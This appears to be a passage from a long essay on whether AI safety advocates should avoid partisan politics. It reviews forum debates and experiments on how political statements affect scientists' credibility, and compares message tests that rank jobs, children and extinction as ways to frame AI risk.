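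Another forum writer, who admits to being no expert on politicization, puts more trust in plain language about things most people value, such as the welfare of future generations. The writer advises advocates to present AI safety as a technical problem where possible, stay out of culture-war disputes, and avoid letting journalists fit the issue into a familiar story such as socialism against capitalism. To keep any single group from seeming to own the issue, research centers could give reporters of different political leanings early access to their findings. The writer also wants regular briefings for both parties and a confidential database where AI companies report safety incidents, so that politicians at least start from the same facts.

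The same writer thinks AI safety could become partisan by association with AI ethics, a field that studies harms such as biased algorithms and that many people see as left-wing. Advocates should avoid merging with that field, but also avoid seeming hostile to it or competing with it for attention.

Advocates can't always avoid politics by sticking to AI. Suppose a reporter asks Ruth about hiring software that rejects qualified Black applicants. She can't decline the question as off topic, because it is about AI. If she calls the issue a distraction from extinction, she attacks the field that studies such harms. She could say that the harm is real and that companies should test their systems before selling them, both to prevent harms like this one and for other reasons. That would probably be neutral enough for most audiences.

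### When two causes might have one root

One reader of the second-cause essay objected that many people in AI safety think AI risk and other political problems are the same problem or have the same root. The reader mentioned coordination failures and the political thinking of Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI. In *Applying right-wing frames to AGI (geo)politics*, Ngo (2025) recommends three right-wing positions that he thinks are underrated by people preparing for AGI (AI that can do most of what humans can).

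Ngo had made a broader case in a talk to effective altruists around the time of the 2024 election. He said that technology is giving talented individuals more and more power while bureaucracy keeps growing. People who worry about powerful individuals tend to see AI risk as anarchy, with terrorists building bioweapons, and they want central control. Those more worried about bureaucracy tend to see the risk as concentrated power, so they want control spread out. Ngo associated the first view with Democrats and the second with Republicans, and he feared that AI safety would split into two hostile camps. He wanted rules with checks and balances strong enough for both sides to trust.

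If he is right, an advocate who proposes a licensing agency needs to understand why a sensible person might fear one. That is a good reason to study politics, but it doesn't mean she should share her political conclusions with every audience.

Ngo used environmentalism in his talk as an example of how a well-meaning movement can do harm. He claimed that environmentalists had caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, and he listed several of their other failures. Much of the discussion afterwards was about those examples. One commenter, who had publicly criticized mainstream environmentalism himself, found the description too extreme to take seriously. Another said that population growth explained most of the gap between American and European economic growth, which Ngo had blamed on regulation.

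Ngo replied that he would rather change a few people's minds a lot than mildly persuade everyone, even if he lost some listeners. But he conceded that so much environmentalism in a talk about AI was "probably a bit of an own goal". His audience was also unusually patient with this sort of argument, and television viewers would be less so.

People who favor leaving unrelated politics out can argue that, even when another problem shares a cause with AI risk, what matters for an advocate is whether working on it would change what happens with AI. Housing shortages and the race to build AI may both come from people failing to coordinate, but zoning reform won't slow the race in time to matter.

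Advocates can agree to leave unrelated politics out and still disagree about which issues are unrelated, partly because they expect AI to go wrong in different ways. One reader thought AI would probably kill everyone, but only after it had made a few people into dictators. He complained that many safety proposals would speed this up by restricting AI to the powerful. He saw limits on presidential or corporate power as part of AI safety. Someone who expects a badly designed system to escape from a laboratory could reasonably consider the same limits unrelated.

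### Stallman and Thunberg

A different reader tested the essay's argument on two activists with more than one cause. Greta Thunberg once treated climate change as an existential threat and reorganized her life around it, but she now seemed to this reader to have dropped the subject, which made the reader wonder what she had really believed. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, posts about Palestine, child development and foreign politics as well as climate, and the reader never doubted that he took climate change seriously. The reader added that someone who fights for decades to save the world should also spend some time making it worth living in.

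The author answered that every unrelated opinion has some downside, even if some activists are less annoying than others, and that Stallman was a poor model. Stallman resigned as president of the Free Software Foundation in 2019, after an outcry over his emails about a sexual assault allegation linked to Jeffrey Epstein. The author considers him an example of a pattern common in AI safety, in which technically brilliant people assume they must be right about everything else and can get away with being rude about it.

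Stallman's resignation shows that a movement can lose its leader over a remark on an unrelated subject. But people were angry because of what he said, not because it was off topic, so the example supports being tactful about unrelated subjects at least as much as staying silent on them.

Thunberg's case is closer to the astronomer's, though she would say that she never changed the subject. At a climate march in Amsterdam in 2023, she gave the stage to a Palestinian speaker and said there could be no climate justice on occupied land. A man took the microphone from her and said he had come for a climate demonstration. Even an advocate who is sure that her causes belong together has to consider people who, like him, came for only one of them.

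Neither example provides much evidence about skeptics. The reader who compared the two activists already cared about climate change, but the essay is mainly about people who don't yet agree.

### What silence costs a forum

One of the right-wing positions Ngo recommends starts from Nathan Cofnas's claim that left-wing egalitarianism is intellectually dominant because of a taboo on discussing group differences in cognitive ability. LessWrong users had argued over that taboo in 2021, when a user called lsusr posted *[Book Review] “The Bell Curve” by Charles Murray* (2021). Murray and Richard Herrnstein's 1994 book is about intelligence and social class in America, and is notorious for what it says about race.

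One member wanted the review removed. They worried that a promising newcomer might hear that the site was a home for racism and never visit, or that someone sympathetic to effective altruism might write off all work on existential risk. A far-right forum might also link to the review, its users might flood the comments, and a *New York Times* reporter might write about them. The member thought the ban would affect fewer than five posts a year, and pointed out that the site's older norm against politics had done no visible harm to other discussions. The member was making the shared-account argument five years before the second-cause essay.

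Ruby, a moderator, left the review up with reduced visibility, reasoning that limits on discussion make it harder to work out what is true and that good outcomes from AI depend on people being able to do that.

Other members disagreed about what a ban would do over time. One worried that agreeing to avoid a few topics now would make it harder to refuse the next few, because each new taboo looks too small to be worth resisting. The phrase "sexual preference", for instance, became a sign of bigotry almost overnight during Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation hearings in 2020.

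Another member thought that allowing the discussion was the greater threat to honesty, and preferred no discussion to a distorted one. This member argued that responsible people with very unpopular views would censor themselves to protect the group, so a debate on such a subject would seem open when it wasn't, and would mislead readers who trusted it.

In a related exchange, a critic replied that leaving things out also distorts the picture. Yudkowsky once described a campaign manager who publishes a candidate's answers to a questionnaire but omits the one that looks bad. The member who favored avoiding the topic said that omissions don't distort the picture if the site openly names the subjects it avoids, because readers then know to look elsewhere.

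That answer works well for Ruth because nobody watching local television expects an AI specialist to have a view on race and intelligence, so her silence doesn't mislead anyone. The same answer works less well on a forum whose members are trying to predict what governments will do about AI, since politics is part of that subject.

*Politics is an EA blindspot* describes what a community loses when it avoids talking about politics. Newcomers notice that nobody prominent discusses it and conclude that it can't matter much. Political research finds few funders, and organizations that analyze politics rarely publish their work, so others can't build on it. The author thinks the spending cuts by Trump's Department of Government Efficiency were probably the biggest event in global health this decade, and that they took most of the community by surprise.

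The author still wants most members to stay nonpartisan, but proposes that a minority be openly partisan, with some on each side, as in corporations and the cryptocurrency industry. Politicians of each party would then deal with people they already regard as allies. This would help with finding champions but break the rule about keeping quiet in public roles. The plan also needs roughly equal numbers on each side, and the author admits that the community leans one way and doesn't know what to do about it. If nine out of ten people who volunteer to be partisan are Democrats, the plan would make AI safety look more Democratic than silence would.

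Some advocates also object to restraint because it feels dishonest. *The current AI strategic landscape* calls for a movement that engages everyone, but its left-wing author has no interest in pretending to be a conservative. The three rules don't require that, since advocates can decline to talk about their politics without faking them. But one commenter on *You're an AI Expert—Not an Influencer* argued that audiences are very good at guessing an expert's politics, and that trying to hide them can destroy trust. He thought a doctor who supported protests during the pandemic should have first given the medical evidence about crowds, then said openly that she judged the cause worth the risk.

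This seems right when the speaker's values affect her advice, as that doctor's did. But Ruth's opinion of rent control doesn't affect what she says about AI, so she isn't hiding anything her audience needs.

### Who could enforce it

The rules are easiest to enforce on organizations. Many AI safety groups are charities, and American tax law already bars charities from supporting or opposing candidates, though it allows them some lobbying on legislation. An employer can also set conditions for its spokespeople.

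Nobody has that power over the movement's most famous figures. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and he doesn't need a grant or a forum account. A funder could refuse money to researchers who post about Gaza, but the refusal would itself become a political story. That leaves peer pressure, and Winga asks advocates to hold each other to a higher standard. *Pragmatisation*, a reply to a different post by Ngo, argues that norms have little effect without a realistic approach to power and money.

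A voluntary norm could even make things worse. Careful people would stop talking about politics, and the public would hear only from people who never agreed to the norm or don't care about it.

How much this matters depends on how far advocates share their credibility. If listeners judge them entirely as a group, one celebrity with a large following can undo the restraint of a hundred others, and the movement badly needs a rule but can't enforce one. If listeners mostly judge each speaker separately, Ruth benefits from her own restraint whatever anyone else does, and she doesn't need a rule to be enforced. The truth is probably in between, with listeners more likely to group together advocates they know little about.

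### Immigration and the military

Advocates who are willing to leave out unrelated politics still have to know which subjects are unrelated. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* lists immigration as unrelated, but some immigration rules affect AI directly. In September 2025, the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire foreign engineers and researchers. Suppose Ruth's group wants to hire a safety researcher from India and can't afford the fee. Ruth then has to decide whether to criticize it on television.

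Concern about AI doesn't settle whether the fee is good. An advocate who wants the United States to stay ahead of China will want more foreign researchers. One who wants all AI development to slow down may be glad if companies struggle to hire. A third may care mostly about staffing safety teams. When people with the same fear reach opposite conclusions, they probably don't need to take a public position on the fee to serve their mission. Immigration also divides the parties far more sharply than AI does, so taking a public position on it would lose advocates a lot of support.

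Ruth should therefore leave the fee out of her public talks. If she wants an exemption for people who test AI systems for the government, she can write to her senators and ask for one. That request is narrow enough to count as part of the mission, and few voters would hear of it.

Military use of AI is easier to classify as related to AI safety. Someone who fears losing control of AI has an obvious reason to care whether it can fire weapons without a human decision. But the subject can still become partisan. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly attacked both the company and effective altruism.

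A commenter told Winga that his advice was outdated because staying out of partisan politics no longer seemed possible. Winga replied that he was advising individuals, not a movement, and that the attack on Anthropic was a symptom of experts straying into partisan politics. That explanation doesn't fit the case very well. Anthropic's earlier reputation may have made it an easier target, but the dispute was about what a customer could do with its AI, and the company could have avoided it only by giving in.

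So Ruth can use the distinction between necessary and unrelated politics to decide whether she has a good reason to speak, but not whether speaking is safe. When AI is part of an existing dispute, Winga suggests showing an understanding of the main positions and then explaining exactly where AI risk comes in. On the military, Ruth could say that people disagree about how strong the armed forces should be, and then that a human should decide whenever a weapon might kill someone. The interviewer may well then ask about a particular war, and Ruth should say that it is outside her expertise.

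## What political statements do to a speaker's credibility

Suppose Ruth answers the interviewer's question about the war after all, and half the audience dislikes her answer. Will those people doubt what she says about AI? Nobody seems to have tested this for AI safety advocates, but researchers have run several experiments on how audiences react to scientists who say something political.

### How audiences judge a speaker

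Most viewers can't check Ruth's claims about AI, so they judge her instead. Researchers call this judgment source credibility, meaning how expert and trustworthy an audience thinks a speaker is. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) asked Dutch readers to rate a scientist's competence and two parts of his trustworthiness: integrity (such as whether he seemed honest) and goodwill (such as whether he cared about society).

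Shared identity also matters. *There is not one public*, a study of how Americans judge scientists, cites a meta-analysis suggesting that trust in a scientific institution carries over to individual scientists depending on whether people think the institution shares their values.

A single remark can change all of these judgments. A Republican who hears Ruth praise a Democratic senator may decide that she is less clever than he thought, that she would slant the evidence to help her party, and that she doesn't care about people like him, while a Democrat may think better of her. How much each changes his mind probably depends on whether Ruth endorsed a candidate, argued for a policy in her own field, or commented on something outside it.

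### Endorsing a candidate

The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how this affected the journal's reputation. In summer 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 American adults online and showed half of them a summary of the endorsement, which criticized Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. Participants then rated how well informed and how unbiased they thought *Nature* was.

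Trump supporters who read about the endorsement rated *Nature* 0.85 standard deviations lower on how informed it was and 0.63 lower on how unbiased it was. Both are large effects for a short message. Biden supporters rated it only 0.11 higher on how informed it was, and their rating of its impartiality hardly changed. The endorsement also had little or no effect on people's views of the two candidates, even on the pandemic and the use of science, the subjects it was about.

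Zhang then offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus, and let them choose the source. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who didn't know about the endorsement asked for the article from *Nature*, compared with about 23% of those who had read about it. The Delta variant was spreading at the time, so the information they turned down could have affected their health.

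Trump supporters who hadn't expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust in the journal as those who were already sure it had. If the same is true of individual speakers, those known for neutrality would lose the most trust by endorsing a candidate. A well-known Democrat who endorsed another Democrat would lose less, because people would expect it.

The experiment also bears on whether one advocate's political statements can damage the credibility of others. After reading about the endorsement, Trump supporters also rated American scientists in general lower, by 0.13 standard deviations for being informed and 0.16 for being unbiased. These drops were 15% to 25% as large as those for *Nature* itself. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalyzed the data in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* and confirmed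 the harm to the journal, but found weaker evidence of harm to scientists generally. Zhang suspected that any wider harm depended on the fame of *Nature*, which many people may see as representing science as a whole. By that reasoning, a partisan remark from Geoffrey Hinton could reduce trust in other people who warn about AI, but a similar remark from Ruth would mostly damage her own credibility.

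Zhang measured everything in one sitting, so nobody knows whether the distrust lasted. Zhang also couldn't say whether *Nature* would have lost as much trust by criticizing Trump without endorsing his opponent.

### Arguing for a policy

Scientists who argue for policies seem to lose less credibility. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed over 1,200 American adults a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. In the mildest version, Wilson only reported a finding about carbon dioxide. In others, he called for unspecified action, lower emissions from coal plants, or more nuclear power plants.

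Wilson lost credibility only when he argued for nuclear power, as one of the researchers explained in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. The loss was small, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. Conservatives trusted him less than other people did for every post, including the one with no advocacy.

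Proposing a controversial policy can lower a scientist's credibility, but it doesn't do so reliably. *Controversy matters*, by Beall, Myers and colleagues, tested this by having a scientist give only information, propose an uncontroversial solution or propose a controversial one on flu, marijuana, severe weather and climate change. In the corrected results, published in Beall and colleagues' *Correction* (2019), the controversial solution lowered credibility by 0.38 on flu compared with information alone. It made no difference on climate change and raised credibility by 0.26 on severe weather.

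Advocacy can also raise a speaker's credibility slightly. Van Sebille and colleagues had 996 Dutch adults read one of two texts by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. He gave only the facts in one text, while in the other he told readers to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers of the second text found him a little more credible, mainly because they rated him higher on goodwill, especially sensitivity. But people who worried less about climate change tended to trust him less when he advocated, while those who worried more trusted him more. That split was small, and few people feel strongly about the subject.

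In a survey of about 900 Americans and Germans, which one of the researchers described in Scientific American, most respondents thought climate scientists should be politically engaged. According to van Sebille and colleagues, the same research found that people saw a fictional scientist who advocated policies as less objective but no less honest, and as acting more in society's interest. Looking less objective apparently does a speaker little harm if listeners think she is acting in their interest.

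Ruth can probably ask for audits of AI systems, which are popular in both parties, without losing much trust. Asking for a treaty is riskier, because the parties disagree about international coordination.

Ruth shouldn't rely on these results too heavily, though. Each of Kotcher's participants saw one Facebook post but not the interview it advertised, and the researchers didn't test rallies or op-eds. Participants also rated all six posts as more scientific than political, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a scientist sounds partisan. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to treat them as permission to say anything they like.

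Zhang uses Donner's theory to reconcile the two experiments. Donner places public statements on a scale that runs from reporting facts, through recommending policies, to recommending political tactics such as joining a protest. The further along the scale a scientist goes, the more he risks alienating people who don't share his politics. Telling people how to vote is near the far end of the scale, further than Kotcher's scientist went.

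### Political opinions on Twitter

In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) studied nearly 98,000 American academics on Twitter between 2016 and 2022. They found that 44% had taken a side on at least one of five divisive issues, such as abortion or immigration, compared with 7% of ordinary American users.

To test how expressing political views affects scientists' credibility, the researchers showed 1,704 Americans five invented scientists. They randomly varied each scientist's sex, field, seniority and university, and signaled their politics with a Twitter biography and a real tweet. Respondents rated each scientist's credibility from 0 to 10. The table shows the change in rating compared with a politically neutral scientist.

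| Scientist's apparent politics | All respondents | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | about the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | about the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

The researchers got nearly the same results from another 2,000 people. Respondents penalized scientists from the other party heavily and gave those from their own party little or no advantage.

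The figures for all respondents depend on how many Democrats took part and which tweets the researchers picked. The strongly Republican tweets may have been more off-putting than the strongly Democratic ones. The figures therefore don't show that Republican opinions always reduce a scientist's credibility three or four times as much as Democratic opinions do.

Advocates of topic restraint would expect scientists to lose more credibility when they tweet about something outside their field. Alabrese and colleagues could roughly test this because some of the tweets in their experiment were about medicine or economics, and they randomly assigned whether the scientist worked in that field. They found no sign that working in the field mattered. This side result is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that speakers who go off topic lose listeners mainly because the listeners disagree with them, not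 because the remarks are distracting.

Another experiment shows that experts can lose credibility even when they stay within their field, if their findings suit one party better than the other. Respondents saw an economist who posted either about economic theory or about new research on how certain policies damage migrants' health. Republicans found the economist who wrote about migrants 12% less credible, while Democrats found the same economist about 9% more credible. Adding "advocate for equality" to the biography lowered credibility among Republicans by another 5%, while adding "proud patriot" raised it by about the same amount.

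An AI researcher who posts a study of biased hiring software could lose credibility with some Republicans in the same way. That isn't a good enough reason to hide the study, but an advocate who wants those Republicans to listen to her about extinction risk might let someone else present it.

Journalists judge scientists in a similar way, which matters to anyone who wants to be interviewed. Alabrese and colleagues asked 135 journalists from several countries to rate three invented scientists. The journalists found the strong Democrat about as credible as the neutral scientist, and the strong Republican 33% less credible. Most of the journalists were liberals. The conservatives marked the Democrat down by 18% to 28%, depending on the question.

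A group of 128 scientists guessed, on average, that posting political opinions reduces trust in scientists by 30%. The measured loss was about 17%, so some scientists may be more cautious than they need to be.

### When somebody else supplies the politics

Opponents can give a speaker a political reputation even if she never mentions politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested the effect of such a reputation, using a chatbot as the speaker. In December 2025 and January 2026, they had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

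Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no warning. Another quarter read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. Half of this group also read about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Altman has given money to both parties, so the researchers could truthfully present such material to both Democrats and Republicans.

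Without a warning, participants moved an average of 1.20 points toward the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4. With the longer partisan warning, they moved 0.86 points, or 28% less (95% interval: 16% to 40%). The share who gave up their original belief entirely was 34% without the warning and 22% with it. The partisan warning reduced persuasion among supporters of both parties, with no significant difference between them. The general warning about bias had no measurable effect.

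ChatGPT was still persuasive, but participants who had read the longer warning wrote more and argued back more. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the warning made people want to defend their side. If participants had just stopped paying attention, they would probably have written less.

Some of this probably applies to people too. ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group, and participants resisted it more because of what someone else had told them about it. A lobbyist could do the same to Ruth by telling Republican legislators that her group is full of Democrats. Her old posts would help him, but he might not need them, since the shorter warning, which didn't mention Altman, cut persuasion by 23%, almost as much as the longer one. Avoiding political statements makes the accusation harder to prove but may not stop it from working.

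The general warning was harmless, which is more encouraging. Ruth can probably admit that she has political opinions like everyone else, as long as she doesn't say which party she favors.

The 28% figure doesn't carry over to Ruth. ChatGPT didn't know about the warning and couldn't answer it, whereas Ruth could point out that she has worked with Republicans, or bring one along. She also has a job and a hometown, which give listeners other reasons to trust or distrust her. But the researchers paid participants to stay for three rounds of conversation. A television viewer who decides that Ruth is a partisan can change the channel, so she would lose all chance of persuading some viewers. DiGiuseppe and Robison also studied a single short conversation about economics, and a reputation built over years may work differently.

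### Neutral speakers and speakers from the audience's own side

Speakers also start with different amounts of trust from different audiences. *Public Trust in Scientists for Cancer Information Across Political Ideologies* (Wheldon, Tallapragada and Thompson, 2025) analyzed a survey of 6,260 American adults and found that 86% trusted scientists on cancer, with an estimated 94% of liberals and 71% of very conservative people doing so. Cancer is much less political than AI regulation, so the gap may well be wider for scientists who talk about AI.

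The gap between liberals' and conservatives' trust in science has also grown recently. *Rapidly diverging public trust in science in the United States* used surveys from 1972 to 2022 and found that conservatives had lost trust while liberals had gained it. But *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* found that the link between political orientation and trust varied a great deal between countries.

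A scientist's field and funding also affect how people see them. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* cites earlier research which found that people think of climate scientists and sociologists as more liberal than chemists or mathematicians, and view publicly funded scientists more favorably than privately funded ones. An AI safety researcher at a state university may therefore get a better hearing than one at an AI company.

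Company leaders have a further problem with Democrats, few of whom still think well of AI companies. Politicians probably reach mostly their own voters, judging by how differently Democrats and Republicans compared Harris and Trump on AI regulation. A pastor or a parent would avoid both problems, but listeners might reasonably wonder how much either knows about AI. Ruth can't learn from the experiments on scientists how far goodwill makes up for a lack of expertise.

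There seems to be little point in finding Democratic speakers for Democratic audiences, since Democrats trusted neutral scientists about as much as Democratic ones. Republicans found a moderately Republican scientist only 3% more credible than a neutral one, but they were 12% more willing to read an article by that scientist. The parties may differ because Republicans expect scientists to be liberal. They would then slightly distrust a neutral scientist, and a mild sign of conservatism would remove that doubt.

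A moderate Republican is therefore probably the best choice to address a Republican club in rural Ohio. The same speaker would do worse than a neutral one on national television, where Democrats are also watching. A strongly partisan speaker is a bad choice in either setting, since even Republicans found the strong Republican less credible than the neutral scientist.

These results are about how credible a scientist seems, but Ruth also wants to persuade people. A Republican speaker might be especially persuasive if he criticizes AI companies that his party is protecting, because he has less to gain by it. But Alabrese and colleagues didn't test whether the scientists in their study changed anyone's mind.

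### Adding up gains and losses

An advocate could accept losing some listeners if she gained enough others, but in the experiments the loss with one side was usually bigger than the gain with the other. As a hypothetical example, one of Ruth's remarks might raise her credibility by 2 points with Democrats and lower it by 6 with Republicans.

She first makes the remark on local television, where 45% of the audience are Democrats, 45% are Republicans and 10% don't react. Her average credibility changes by

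0.45 × 2 − 0.45 × 6 = 0.9 − 2.7 = −1.8 points.

The next evening she repeats it to an audience that is 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans:

0.90 × 2 − 0.10 × 6 = 1.8 − 0.6 = +1.2 points.

With these numbers, and if nobody is indifferent, her gains and losses cancel out when three-quarters of the audience are Democrats. Real audiences may have to be more lopsided. Biden supporters' opinion of how well informed *Nature* was rose by 0.11 standard deviations while Trump supporters' fell by 0.85, so the two effects would have cancelled out only if almost 90% of the journal's readers were Biden supporters. In the Twitter experiment, Democrats gave Democratic scientists little or no extra credibility, so no mixture of Democrats and Republicans would have made up for the loss.

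Ruth could easily misjudge the effect of her remark, because she gets most of her feedback from people like those at the second event. They applaud, and on average they do trust her more. If someone posts a recording, though, the audience becomes much more like the one on television.

Even a true average is the wrong measure if Ruth wants a law that needs votes from both parties. Suppose her credibility starts at 52 points with each party's voters, and legislators will support her bill only if their own voters give her at least 50. After the remark, she has 54 points with Democrats and 46 with Republicans. Her average in an audience that is nine-tenths Democrats has risen from 52 to 53.2, but Republican legislators no longer support the bill, so it fails. The extra points with Democrats don't help, because Democratic legislators were already going to vote for it.

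Real legislators don't follow such a simple rule, but the arithmetic of votes is similar. If each party held 50 Senate seats and every Democrat voted for a treaty, Ruth would still need 17 Republicans to reach two-thirds, and more trust among Democrats wouldn't provide them. The effect of her remark on the vote therefore depends on the reaction of the party whose votes she still needs.

An advocate is in a different position in a state where one party can pass the law by itself. In California, where Democrats have large majorities in both chambers, she can lose some Republicans and still be better off if a remark makes Democratic legislators keener on her bill. But she should have some reason to think it will have that effect before she makes it, since the Democrats in the Twitter experiment were no more impressed by a scientist who agreed with them.

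## Which concerns about AI reach general audiences

Once Ruth has decided not to talk about wars or candidates, she still has to choose which danger from AI to talk about. She could start with layoffs, chatbots that befriend children, or extinction. Campaigners have begun to use message tests to choose. Dangers that affect people's daily lives do best in most of these tests, though the tests don't all measure the same thing.

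### How a message test works

In a basic message test, researchers divide people at random into groups, show each group a different short text, and then ask everyone the same questions. Ideally, a control group reads nothing about AI. Because chance decides who reads what, a large difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the texts.

Suppose 1,000 people read Ruth's paragraph about layoffs, 1,000 read her paragraph about extinction, and a control group of 1,000 read neither. Afterwards, support for regulating AI companies is 60% in the layoffs group, 55% in the extinction group, and 50% in the control group. The layoffs paragraph raised support by ten points and the extinction paragraph by five. Without the control group, Ruth would know only that the layoffs paragraph did five points better, and couldn't tell whether the extinction paragraph had raised or lowered support.

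Researchers can measure attention (whether people click on a message or keep reading), agreement, intention to act, and actual behavior, such as signing a real petition. Most stop at agreement or intention, which predict behavior imperfectly. In two recent experiments, chatbots persuaded many people to sign real petitions, but larger effects on opinions did not predict larger effects on behavior.

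### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in detail against leading with extinction. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which had already surveyed people in five countries to find those who might take political action on AI. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four take extinction risk seriously, and they wanted to know which messages would get the public to press for regulation. They name no outside funder.

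In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 American adults, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the best and the worst at making them want to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling.

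A simple way to score a message is to subtract its "worst" picks from its "best" picks and divide by the number of times it appeared. In this survey, each message appeared about 3,540 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18). With 1,200 best picks and 500 worst picks, a message would score 700 ÷ 3,540, or about 0.2. Every question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the 18 scores average zero.

The method stops people from calling everything important. But a low score can't show that a message has no effect, because some message has to come last even if all 18 work well, and the survey had no control group.

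Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children, the three of which scored similarly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk had the lowest average. Wording also mattered, since the mental health theme would have averaged zero without one message about a chatbot therapist that left the speaker unsure what was real.

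In the paper's detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract, however, says it did worst in every group. Trump voters and the oldest respondents responded relatively well to messages about weapons of mass destruction, so people don't seem to reject every message about mass death. They may find it easier to believe in a weapon than in a machine that escapes human control.

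An average can also hide a small group of enthusiasts, and campaigns depend on such people. Suppose Ruth speaks to 1,000 people. A talk about jobs makes each of them two percentage points more likely to phone a legislator, producing about 20 extra calls. A talk about extinction has no effect on 950 of them but gives the other 50 an even chance of phoning, producing about 25 calls. The talk about extinction produces more calls, even though nearly everyone in the room would rank the talk about jobs higher.

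Trippenbach and his colleagues also ran focus groups, which gave another reason for caution about jobs. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. An advocate who starts with layoffs may therefore have to explain what the government could do about them.

### Why extinction might not motivate people

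Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why concerns about extinction did poorly with general audiences. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and they remember information better when it relates to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they borrowed these ideas from other subjects and have no direct evidence that the ideas apply to AI.

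One of their own examples counts against the first explanation. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is full of death, but they credit it with changing public opinion. They explain that viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If that is right, the trouble with extinction from AI may be less that it frightens people than that they can't picture it. When pollsters asked British adults to name the most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, 58% mentioned climate change, 42% mentioned nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and only about 9% mentioned AI.

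People can easily picture harm to a child. Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news reports that 16-year-old Adam Raine had killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed low even after the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023. Search figures are rough evidence of attention, because a few days of news coverage can move them a lot.

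In Seismic's five-country survey of about 10,000 people in June 2025, 60% were worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Many respondents connected AI with a wider complaint that the economy works for other people. A former teacher in Lancashire made the same complaint in *UK Compass*, a report on British opinion: "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." An advocate who talks only about unemployment figures may miss this complaint, since people in Seismic's focus groups often talked about respect and being replaceable.

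### A British trial with a different ranking

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, reported a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The forum essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology founder new to AI safety, relies heavily on this trial.

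Extinction ranked last in this study too, but jobs scored well below the top concern, the environment. Trippenbach and his colleagues had not tested any environmental messages, so they couldn't have found the same result. The difference in country probably also matters, since British workers have stronger legal protection against dismissal than Americans do.

The top score is exactly 100, so the researchers probably rescaled the index to its strongest theme. In that case, extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that it was one-seventh as effective as the top theme. If the original figures were close together, extinction could have been only slightly less effective.

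Social Change Lab had asked for $52,750 in a Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, to run experiments and interviews in Britain and the United States. It wanted to learn why so few of the people who worry about AI join a campaign. The group has worked on climate activism for years, and its donors over the previous year included the Climate Emergency Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation. None of this invalidates a randomized trial, though it would be good to see a group with other interests repeat the result on environmental harms.

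### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Some critics have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction captures too much attention. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which the article *Big bang, low bar* disputes, called on people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already doing harm. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, wanted to test the critics' claim rather than find a campaign slogan when they wrote *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

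The three experiments ran online in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people split between the United States and Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Different groups read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject. Participants then rated statements about what AI could cause, how likely it was to happen within ten years, and how much it would matter.

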